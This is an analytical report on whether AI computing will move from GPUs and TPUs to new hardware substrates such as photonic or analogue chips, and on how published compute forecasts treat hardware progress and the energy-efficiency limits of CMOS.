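# Will AI computing move beyond GPUs and TPUs? New hardware technologies and the forecasting of AI compute

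## What would count as a move beyond GPUs and TPUs

Graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs) are the digital silicon chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. Nvidia dominates the market for GPUs, and Google designs TPUs. Both are accelerators, chips that give up some of an ordinary processor's flexibility for speed at the arithmetic AI needs. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, and Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

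All these chips are made of silicon transistors in an arrangement called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). In a digital CMOS chip, each transistor acts as a switch, and high and low voltages represent 1 and 0. Physicists and start-ups have proposed other ways to do the same arithmetic, including interfering beams of light, electric currents that add where wires meet, and transistors made of materials other than silicon. A forecaster who wants to know whether any of these will take over must first define what would count as a takeover, which requires some knowledge of what present chips do.

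### The arithmetic and the memory traffic

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, each of which holds a table of numbers called weights. Suppose the input is (3, 2) and a layer has two rows of weights, (0.5, −1) and (2, 1). The first output is 0.5 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = −0.5, and the second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The network then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes (0, 8) to the next layer. Computing the two outputs takes four multiply-accumulates. Each is a multiplication followed by an addition to a running total, which engineers count as two operations. In a language model, the tables have thousands of rows and columns. A table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights takes 64 million multiply-accumulates for each token (a word or piece of a word). When many tokens are processed together, their inputs also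 form a table, and the computation becomes a multiplication of two matrices.

Most of these multiplications do not depend on each other's results, so a chip can do many at once. GPUs had the parallel units for this because computer graphics needs similar arithmetic, and Nvidia later added blocks dedicated to multiplying small matrices. The TPU has a grid of multipliers at its core, typically 128 by 128. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, explains that the weights sit in the grid while the inputs stream through it. Each cell multiplies its weight by an input, adds the sum from the cell above, and passes the result down. A full grid of this size completes 16,384 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle.

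Chip designers have also gained speed by lowering precision, the number of bits used to represent each value. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

The multipliers on a GPU or TPU get the weights from separate memory chips beside the processor, and the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processor is the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes in that time, or about 295 operations for each byte. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the same online textbook from Google DeepMind, *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates how many operations a multiplication performs for each byte it moves. Multiplying B tokens by a D-by-F table of weights, with two bytes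 per number, takes 2BDF operations and moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes. When B is much smaller than D and F, the ratio of operations to bytes is close to B. An H100 therefore reaches full speed only when it applies each weight to about 300 tokens per load. With a single token, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

The imbalance has grown from 139 operations per byte on Nvidia's older V100 to 312 on the recent B200, according to *PAT* (2025), a paper on faster text generation. Reading from memory also takes far more energy than arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit read from off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures are for an old manufacturing process, so only the rough size of the gap applies to newer chips. Still, a device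 that multiplied instantly and with no energy would save little in a task that uses each weight once and then fetches the next.

### What training and inference demand

Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly running text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, working out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusting all the weights. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per weight per token. For Meta's LLaMA-3, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, that gives the 6.3 × 10^24 operations that Patel and Singh list. Training handles many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters a lot. It also needs fast links among thousands of chips, weights that the hardware can rewrite constantly, and enough precision to register small adjustments.

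Inference, or running the finished model, takes about two operations per weight per token and doesn't change the weights. The chip first reads the whole prompt in one pass, so many tokens share each weight, as in training. It then writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again at each step. For a model of 200 billion weights spread over 32 fourth-generation TPUs, How To Scale Your Model calculates that loading the weights takes at least about 10 milliseconds per token. Serving many users together lets them share each load. But each user's conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must reread too. For LLaMA-3 70B, this store takes up 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, on top of 140 gigabytes of weights.

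*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on text generation, models four constraints: memory bandwidth, memory capacity, arithmetic, and the delay when chips synchronise. A new kind of multiplier eases the arithmetic constraint but may not help with the other three. Training also has to update weights repeatedly, so a device whose weights are slow or difficult to rewrite could be useful for inference but unsuitable for training.

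### Four levels of change

Hardware can change at the level of the device, circuit, architecture or system. The device is the smallest working part, currently a silicon transistor. A circuit joins devices to perform a function such as multiplication. The architecture is the arrangement of computing units, memory and wiring on the chip, and the system is everything that connects chips.

A substrate here means the physical devices and effects that carry out the computation. A new device changes the substrate, but a new circuit changes it only if the circuit computes by a different physical effect. New architectures and systems do not change it.

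| Hardware | Where the change lies | New substrate? |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | Architecture | No |
| Wafer-sized chip | Architecture | No |
| Chip with all its memory on board | Architecture | No |
| Chip with one model wired in | Circuit and architecture | No |
| Optical cables between digital chips | System | No |
| Analogue arithmetic in ordinary silicon | Circuit | Yes, through the effect; the transistors stay |
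| Transistors of another material | Device | Yes, though the chip may still be a GPU |
| Photonic processor | Device and everything above it | Yes |

Some of the chips in the "no" rows look more unusual than those in the "yes" rows. The WSE-3, from the American company Cerebras, is a single piece of silicon measuring 46,225 square millimetres, compared with 814 for an H100. The start-up Groq's chip keeps all its data in 230 megabytes of on-chip memory and reads it at 80 trillion bytes a second, about 24 times the H100's rate, but a 70-billion-weight model needs about 576 of these chips, according to Patel and Singh. Both designs aim to reduce memory traffic, and both use ordinary CMOS transistors. A chip with one model wired in doesn't need to load the weights at all, because they are fixed in its circuitry, but it too uses ordinary transistors.

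Optical links between chips can be confused with photonic processors, which use light to do multiplication. Google already joins blocks of 64 TPUs with reconfigurable optical links, but the light in them only carries results from one digital chip to another.

Analogue arithmetic in ordinary silicon is the hardest case to classify. These chips represent numbers as voltages or currents, and they can add by joining currents on a wire, without an adding circuit. Because existing factories can make them, someone mainly interested in how fast production could grow has reason to group them with CMOS, while someone asking whether the limits of digital switching still constrain AI has reason to separate them. The limits of digital switching matter more for a forecast of computing power, because past trends describe digital chips. Analogue silicon should therefore count as a move beyond GPUs and TPUs,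 though it could reach volume production sooner than a technology that needs new factories.

Published classifications draw these lines differently. Patel and Singh group neuromorphic (brain-inspired), photonic and analogue in-memory designs as "emerging substrates", although many neuromorphic chips use ordinary digital CMOS. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on forecasting AI hardware, treats chip architectures and "hardware paradigms" as separate sources of progress, and names optical and quantum computing as possible next paradigms. But it counts the integrated circuit as a new paradigm after the transistor, even though an integrated circuit is many transistors on one piece of silicon.

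Any real photonic or analogue machine will also contain a good deal of digital CMOS for control, memory and signal conversion. A workable test is whether devices other than digital CMOS perform more than half of the multiply-accumulates when the machine runs a neural network. A machine that combined a new memory technology with digital multipliers would fail this test, even if the memory sped up text generation more than any new multiplier could.

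### Three questions for 2035

With that test, we can split "Will AI computing move beyond GPUs and TPUs by 2035?" into at least three questions that a referee could settle, because the move could mean a product, a share of the market or a change at the frontier.

The product version of the question is whether, by the end of 2035, a major cloud provider will rent out processors that use a new substrate for neural-network work, or an AI company will run a paid service on them. Epoch AI uses a similar rule for its hardware database, which includes GPUs and TPUs that have trained a notable model or that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning. The wording has to exclude trials, because if it required only that a processor be "sold" and used in a "data centre", one evaluation unit in a university machine room would qualify. Even the stricter wording could be met with very little hardware,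 so a "yes" would barely change a forecast of total computing power.

A much higher bar is for the new hardware to supply a tenth of the new AI computing capacity sold worldwide in some year up to 2035. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. Deliveries of TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued to 2035, a tenth of that year's sales would be about 380 times all the capacity sold in 2026. Growth will probably slow, but even at 1.5-fold a year, a tenth of 2035 sales would be almost four times the 2026 total.

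The measure needs changes before it can settle this version of the question. Epoch AI tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so a photonic start-up's sales would not appear in the total. An analogue chip also has no exact 8-bit rate to use in the calculation. Even for digital chips, the result depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when counted in 8-bit operations and 4.6-fold when counted by performance at inference for AI agents.

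The frontier version of the question is whether a developer will train a leading model mainly on the new hardware. "Leading" should be defined by rank, say one of the ten largest training runs of its year, because a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. Epoch AI put the largest training run then known, that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, with training compute for frontier language models growing roughly fivefold a year. "Mainly" should count only the passes that compute adjustments to the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model improves by attempting tasks, much of the computation is inference, used to generate text. Hardware that cannot compute these adjustments might therefore do more than half the operations of a training run.

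These versions do not fall in a strict order from weakest to strongest. Inference hardware could take a tenth of the market without training anything, and one company could train a frontier model on machines that make up 2% of the year's sales. Suppose that in 2033 two cloud companies install a total of 20,000 photonic processors, each as fast as ten H100s, and rent them out for inference, and that nothing larger follows. The product version resolves "yes". The capacity version resolves "no", because 200,000 H100-equivalents are only a tenth of the TPU deliveries in a single quarter of 2026, and the frontier version also resolves "no". A forecaster can therefore consistently give 60% to the product version and 3% to the frontier version, and two people who give those different numbers may agree about the future but be answering different questions.

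Without such wording, either side can claim to have been right whatever happens. An enthusiast can point to January 2026, when OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras, and say that the move beyond the GPU has begun, though every transistor involved is CMOS. A sceptic can look at a photonic processor that does most of the arithmetic in a rack and call it an accessory to the digital chips around it. The meaning of "GPU" can also shift. *How to Scale Your Model* describes GPUs as changing rapidly to fill the niche for which Google designed the TPU. People also count GPUs differently. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Nvidia's chief executive reported 6 million Blackwell GPUs sold where the usual count gives 3 million, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. If Nvidia one day sells a photonic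 processor under the name GPU, a question about "GPUs" will miss the change in technology.

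## What present compute forecasts assume about hardware

Forecasters of AI computing power rarely consider what kind of chip will supply it. They multiply a few quantities, each with its own trend, and only one or two of these describe the hardware.

### The factors behind a training run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example. Epoch AI puts its training run at about 4 × 10^25 operations, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. An H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024, so the chips were worth some $450 million. Each of those dollars bought about 3.5 × 10^10 operations a second at peak speed, and 72 days is 6.2 million seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 10^26 operations. The run did about 40% of that, and this fraction is its utilisation. In general:

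training computation = spending on chips × operations per second per dollar × time × utilisation

A new substrate would mainly change the second factor, though a very fast processor that is often idle because it is waiting for data would also lower the fourth.

Some forecasters count only the share of each chip's lifetime that a training run uses toward the run's cost. In a 2023 model, Epoch AI divided the number of operations a GPU can do in its lifetime by the GPU's price and got about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. At that rate, a budget of $61 million, Epoch's estimate for the largest run that year, buys 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Operations per dollar already accounts for time, so multiplying by the length of the run would count it twice.

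Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Many forecasts of AI progress use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The factors behind compute growth multiply, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the logarithm of the total multiple. On these figures, better and cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute (log 1.49 / log 5), and more spending and longer runs account for the rest. The 90% interval for price-performance growth is 36% to 66% a year, which puts the hardware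 share between 19% and 31%. The dashboard also reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the 5-fold estimate.

But the two periods differ, and hardware's share of growth depends heavily on the period. The sales data behind the price-performance figure allow a comparison over the same years. Buyers spent about three times as much on AI chips in 2024 as in 2023, while performance per dollar rose by 23%, so hardware accounts for about 15% of that year's growth in purchased performance. Between 2024 and 2025, spending rose 1.6-fold and performance per dollar rose by 91%, which makes hardware's share 57%. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025, the share is a quarter again, but neither year was close to that average. The data are also rough, since Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates a 90% interval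 that spans a factor of about two.

Training compute has also grown faster than newly sold capacity, which has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can make up the difference for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Neither this concentration nor rapid growth in spending can continue indefinitely, and improvements in hardware would then account for a larger share of any remaining growth.

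At present rates, a one-off tenfold gain in operations per dollar from a new substrate would equal almost six years of price-performance growth, but only about 17 months of growth in training compute.

### Why price-performance moves in jumps

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The figure of 49% a year combines growth of 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024 with later growth at a rate close to doubling every year.

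Individual chips hardly changed in that time. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price is 1, Nvidia's GB200 was at 1.72 when it appeared in late 2024 and 1.76 a year later, a rise due only to the adjustment for inflation. But buyers switched to newer chips. In the third quarter of 2024, 71% of spending went to the H100 and the similar H200. By the end of 2025, 79% went to the GB200 and the newer GB300. The GB300 is at 2.33 on the same scale.

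So the twelve quarters contain only one full change of generation, and the growth rate depends on how one measures it. Comparing the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, or 49% growth a year over nine years.

Prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e stands at 5.88, two and a half times the GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If Google bought a larger share of all chips, measured hardware progress would speed up even without new chips. Profit also distorts claims for new technologies. When a start-up compares its manufacturing cost with an H100's selling price, some of the advantage it reports is Nvidia's profit.

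Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each value. By this measure, a move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the operations a training run can do but adds almost nothing to the 49%, so the hardware share above may be a little low. The series covers 24 chips, all digital accelerators, and leaves out Groq and Cerebras.

### A new substrate inside the trend line

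None of the main published forecasts includes a separate term for a new computing substrate. The oldest is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI published a model in 2023 and later a study of whether training could keep growing until 2030. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) provides the compute figures for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Two other models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, treat better hardware as a product of research.

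| Forecast | Hardware gain assumed | New substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, to 2100 | 1.32-fold a year in operations per dollar, up to a millionfold | Hidden in the trend |
| Epoch AI's 2023 model, to 2100 | GPU trend, plus up to 250-fold from specialisation | Excluded |
| Epoch AI's study, to 2030 | 1.28-fold a year in operations per joule | Excluded |
| Dean, to 2027 | 1.35-fold a year in performance per chip area | Excluded |
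| Davidson's model and GATE | Depends on hardware research | Hidden in the returns to research |

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. In her model, as summarized in Lennart Heim's 2021 essay *Transformative AI and Compute*, the price of an operation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling six orders of magnitude.

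Cotra based her forecast of the rate at which compute prices would fall partly on past changes in hardware. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than before, and she accepted that recent data are usually the better guide. But she would not extend the slower trend over a period several times as long, because the older, faster trend had lasted through more than one change in "hardware paradigms". Rose Hadshar quotes this reasoning in her comparison of Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament.

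Heim separates three sources of hardware progress. The first is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is a useful guide to speed only within an era, and ordinary processors stopped keeping pace with it around 2005. The second is architecture, such as the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs, which brought AI gains far beyond the growth in transistor numbers. The third is the hardware paradigm. Heim expects the whole field to move to a new paradigm once it is cheaper and more efficient than the old one, but he gives no date or size for such a move. He places new semiconductor materials within the current paradigm, so a transistor made of another material counts as a new substrate in this report but not as a new paradigm in Heim's terms.

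His categories help break down Cotra's medium-term estimate, a 144-fold gain over about 20 years, none of which comes from a new paradigm. More efficient transistors (Moore's law) contribute a factor of 3, and designing chips for deep learning contributes a factor of 6. Cotra thought that cutting the cost of communication, then 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, could provide a factor of 3 of that 6, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic the other 2. The remaining factor of 8 comes from three economic changes, each worth a factor of 2: chipmakers spread their research costs over more years, buyers keep chips longer, and larger scale and further specialisation lower costs.

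Two of those economic factors depend on hardware progress slowing down. If a new substrate restarted rapid progress, chips would become obsolete sooner and some of the saving would disappear. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, a GPU lasts 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in chip speed, so it lasts three years with 30% growth and twelve with no growth. Multiplying Cotra's 144 by ten to account for a tenfold hardware jump would therefore overstate the result.

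Cotra's ceiling, though, is a millionfold gain, about 7,000 times the gains she could list. She allowed for improvements to silicon that nobody had yet thought of and for a move to an "exotic form of hardware". In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she mentions companies working on optical computing and writes, "I would bet that effective FLOP per dollar will eventually move past the plateau". She considered three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing more distant.

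If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, the 144-fold gain lasts about 18 years, to around 2038, while the millionfold gain takes 50. The forecast therefore needs no new substrate until the late 2030s, when it begins to require either one or advances in silicon that Cotra could not name. She thought the forecast solid only to about 2040 and called her hardware prices the estimates most likely to be "knowably mistaken". In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that announced the report, she also warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

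Cotra's hardware assumption has done fairly well so far. Epoch AI estimates growth of 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which is faster than her 1.32-fold, but her figure lies just below the estimate's 90% interval. The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a comparison by John Crox and finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on both spending and operations per dollar. Their large error was in algorithms. They expected about 1.3-fold improvement a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3-fold, and over five years that gap compounds to a factor of about 65. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. A forecaster with limited time may learn more from checking the assumption about algorithms than from studying photonics, at least for forecasts that end before the late 2030s.

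The essay also reports an objection from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra used a single fixed halving time instead of a distribution that changes over time. This matters particularly for a new substrate, because one halving time cannot represent, say, a 5% chance of a hundredfold jump in the 2030s.

### Forecasts that stay with known chips

Epoch AI's 2023 model has two hardware terms. One extends the growth in speed of the best GPUs. The other adds gains from specialisation, such as more parallel units, better use of memory and lower precision, up to a 250-fold limit. These gains are all architecture in Heim's sense. The limit is based on the history of the TPU, whose first version was 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs of its time and whose third version brought roughly another factor of ten. In the typical simulation, specialisation adds a tenth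 of an order of magnitude a year and would take 24 years to reach the limit. The printed formula takes the larger of the growing gain and the limit, but a cap requires the smaller, so anyone reusing the model should check the code.

The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, and its 90th percentile was 2084. Leaving out a new computing substrate can hardly affect a date six years ahead, but it could matter a good deal for the late dates, which come from simulations where silicon, spending and algorithms remain insufficient for transformative AI for decades.

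Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year through 2030 and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 5,000 times the Llama run, would probably be feasible. Energy efficiency is the important hardware number in this forecast because Epoch AI expected electrical power to run short before anything else. Between 2010 and 2024, the operations per joule of GPUs used for AI grew 1.28-fold a year, a rate that would give a 4-fold gain by 2030. Epoch AI added a factor of 2 for 8-bit arithmetic and a factor of 3 for longer runs, which spread the energy over more time. Together these three factors cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

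A new hardware technology could change only the first of the three factors. If it made training another ten times more efficient, the same run would need 0.6 gigawatts. Chip production would still rule out a run ten times as large. Epoch AI's central estimate of what chip factories could support was 9 × 10^29 operations, only 4.5 times the size of the run it thought feasible. The new processors would also need their own manufacturing capacity.

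Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, with 1.35-fold coming from more performance per unit of chip area and 1.65-fold from making more chips. The 1.35-fold figure is a past trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. A Rubin GPU should do six times as many 16-bit operations as an H100 on about 2.4 times the area, a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area in three years. The leading AI company's share of the stock also grows 1.5-fold a year in this forecast, so its computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. Better chips, measured by performance per unit of area, explain about a quarter of that growth.

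Dean's definition of AI-relevant computing covers any device that passes two thresholds, one for performance and one for performance per area. The projection, however, is based on the production lines of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and on the supply of fast memory. Dean expects AI systems to help design chips by 2027, but this raises the average chip's performance only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, mostly through chips specialised for inference. Leaving out a new computing substrate is reasonable in a forecast published in April 2025 and ending in December 2027, and becomes a problem only if someone extends the 1.35-fold trend into the 2030s.

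### Hardware as a product of research

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE both divide software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast how AI will automate them. Automation increases the amount of research, which produces better hardware sooner, so hardware progress can speed up rather than continue at a fixed past rate. Both models still represent hardware improvement as a single number, and the same gain could come from smaller transistors, a better arrangement of memory or a photonic processor.

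Some survey questions also cover new hardware implicitly. In the tournament that Hadshar describes, forecasters estimated the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed "with a widely-used processor" in 2024, 2030 and 2050. A photonic processor would count once enough people used it, so each answer for 2050 already includes some assumption about new hardware, whether or not the forecaster thought about it. Adding a separate allowance for photonics to such an answer may count it twice.

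## How much improvement digital silicon has left

Chip buyers have little reason to risk an unfamiliar technology while each new GPU is much better than the last. A rival device also has to compete with future GPUs: if GPUs become 40% more energy-efficient every year, a device that starts out ten times as efficient loses its lead in about seven years. The sooner silicon stops improving, the more of its lead the device keeps, and the more reason investors have to pay for the new factories and software it needs.

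Energy efficiency, in operations per joule, is the most useful measure of the room left, because physics limits it directly.

### The energy cost of one operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient a digital CMOS chip could ever become. They start from the Landauer limit. An ordinary logic gate destroys information: an AND gate turns two bits into one, and if the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Markov, in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, a 2014 review, notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21,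 which is kT without the ln 2, but their other uncertainties are far larger.)

A transistor that switched on so little energy would make frequent errors because of heat, so a reliable one probably needs 10 to 100 times as much. The chip must also charge the wires between transistors. Hence:

energy per operation = switching energy × number of switches + wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

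Ho and colleagues give each quantity a range for the best possible chip doing 4-bit arithmetic.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | Bare multiplier, up to one with tenfold overhead |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | Tenfold improvement, up to today's value |
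| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of transistors |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One per switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Practical minimum, up to the industry roadmap |

A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch in any one operation, which gives the figure of 30 switches. The upper figure allows for control circuits and assumes that no transistors are idle.

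At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), switching uses 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10^-17, which gives about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times. In most draws one of the two terms makes up most of the sum, so their central result is lower, at 4.7 × 10^15. Their printed range for the wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, matches a calculation that uses the voltage rather than its square, while the central result seems to use the square. Anyone reusing the model should recalculate that range.

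The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This puts the limit for 16-bit arithmetic at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. An H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a roughly 200-fold gain. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold. This range covers roughly one standard deviation either way, so even on their own model there is about a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside it.

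### What a 200-fold gain would take

Wires use much of the energy in current chips. By the paper's figures, a wire is about 240 nanometres long and runs at 0.7 volts. Moving to the middle of the ranges would cut the energy needed to charge it about 130-fold: 8-fold from lower voltage, 5-fold from shorter wires and 3-fold from lower capacitance.

The industry plans much smaller improvements. Capacitance per metre has stayed the same since 2007, and in the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, it stays the same for another 15 years. In that roadmap, transistor spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, with the supply voltage falling to 0.6 volts. Together these changes would cut energy use by a factor of 1.7.

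Chips could also switch fewer transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. If designers removed all this overhead and the roadmap held, the total gain would be about 17-fold, well below the bottom of the published range.

The difference between 17 and 200 depends mainly on voltage. One study that the paper cites found that a multiplier is most efficient at around 0.2 volts. Another argued that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage down and 0.3 to supply enough current. At 0.5 volts, the energy saving from lower voltage is only twofold. Low-voltage transistors are also slower. Markov notes that spreading work over slower, lower-voltage processor cores saves energy if coordination adds little overhead, but the same work then takes more silicon,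 which raises the hardware cost. For these reasons, the lower half of the 50-to-1,000 range deserves more weight than the simulation gives it.

The estimate also leaves out memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading from off-chip memory takes about 5 picojoules a bit, or 80 for a 16-bit weight. If 300 tokens share the read, it adds 0.13 picojoules to each operation. An H100 now uses a total of about 0.7 picojoules per operation, and at the CMOS limit the arithmetic would need only 0.003. Unless memory improved too, or more tokens shared each read, the total energy per operation would fall about fivefold instead of 200-fold. The rest of the data centre matters as well, because GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

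Limits on energy efficiency eventually limit how far the price of computing can fall, because chips still need electricity. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free and efficiency rose 200-fold, the total cost of an operation would fall by a factor of roughly 2,000. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could raise that to about 32,000. In Cotra's forecast, the price of computing can fall by up to a factor of a million from its 2020 level. On these figures, digital CMOS cannot achieve that unless electricity becomes much cheaper.

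### When silicon would reach the limit

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the usual rate of progress. At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years, so silicon would reach its limit around 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. It would reach the limit around 2034 if only a 50-fold gain is possible, and around 2043 if a 1,000-fold gain is possible.

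In November 2026 Epoch AI again gave a rate of roughly 40% a year, but it also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29%. The lower rate looks closer to the truth, because Epoch AI's example, a threefold gain between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and B200 of 2024, works out at 32% a year. At 29%, the central date moves to 2043, and the dates for the smaller and larger gains move to 2037 and 2049.

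Nvidia's latest chip shows how much the rate of improvement depends on numerical precision. According to Nvidia, the Rubin GPU of 2026 performs 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, four times as many as the H100. Dean had expected six times as many. Tom's Hardware reports, from an unofficial source, that Rubin's power rating is 2.3 kilowatts, up from the 1.8 that Nvidia first announced. The H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts. At Rubin's reported rating, efficiency at 16 bits has risen only 1.2-fold in four years, or 1.6-fold at the original rating. At 8 bits it has risen about 2.7-fold, or 28% a year.

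| Operations per joule | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | Not supported |
| Rubin (2026), at 2.3 kilowatts | 1.7 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| CMOS limit, central estimate | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Gain left after Rubin | 170-fold | 150-fold | 310-fold |

Speed alone does not show this slowdown. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. Rubin is slightly ahead of that trend, but it draws more than three times as much power as the H100.

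At 28% a year, a 150-fold gain over Rubin at 8 bits would take until about 2046. The 17-fold case, counted from the H100, would be reached much sooner, in 2030 at 40% a year or 2033 at 29%. All these dates assume that progress keeps its pace until it reaches the limit. It will more likely slow down well before then, and a slowdown is enough to make buyers look for other hardware.

Markov's examples show why any such limit should not be trusted too far. By the usual rule of optics, lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not be able to print 65-nanometre features, but chipmakers adapted them for 14-nanometre processes. Engineers have also overestimated progress, as when an industry roadmap predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation that reached 3 to 4 gigahertz.

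### The distance to the Landauer limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, estimates that energy efficiency can improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within the present paradigm and about 6 before reaching the Landauer limit. The first figure is the 200-fold estimate of Ho and colleagues. For the second, Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, or about 10 with some intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase 3 × 10^20 bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations.

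The 200-fold gain is measured from an H100 at 16 bits, while the larger one is measured from a chip that does about 10^13 8-bit operations per joule. If both are measured from Rubin at 8 bits, the CMOS limit is 2.2 orders of magnitude away and Forethought's ceiling is 6.6.

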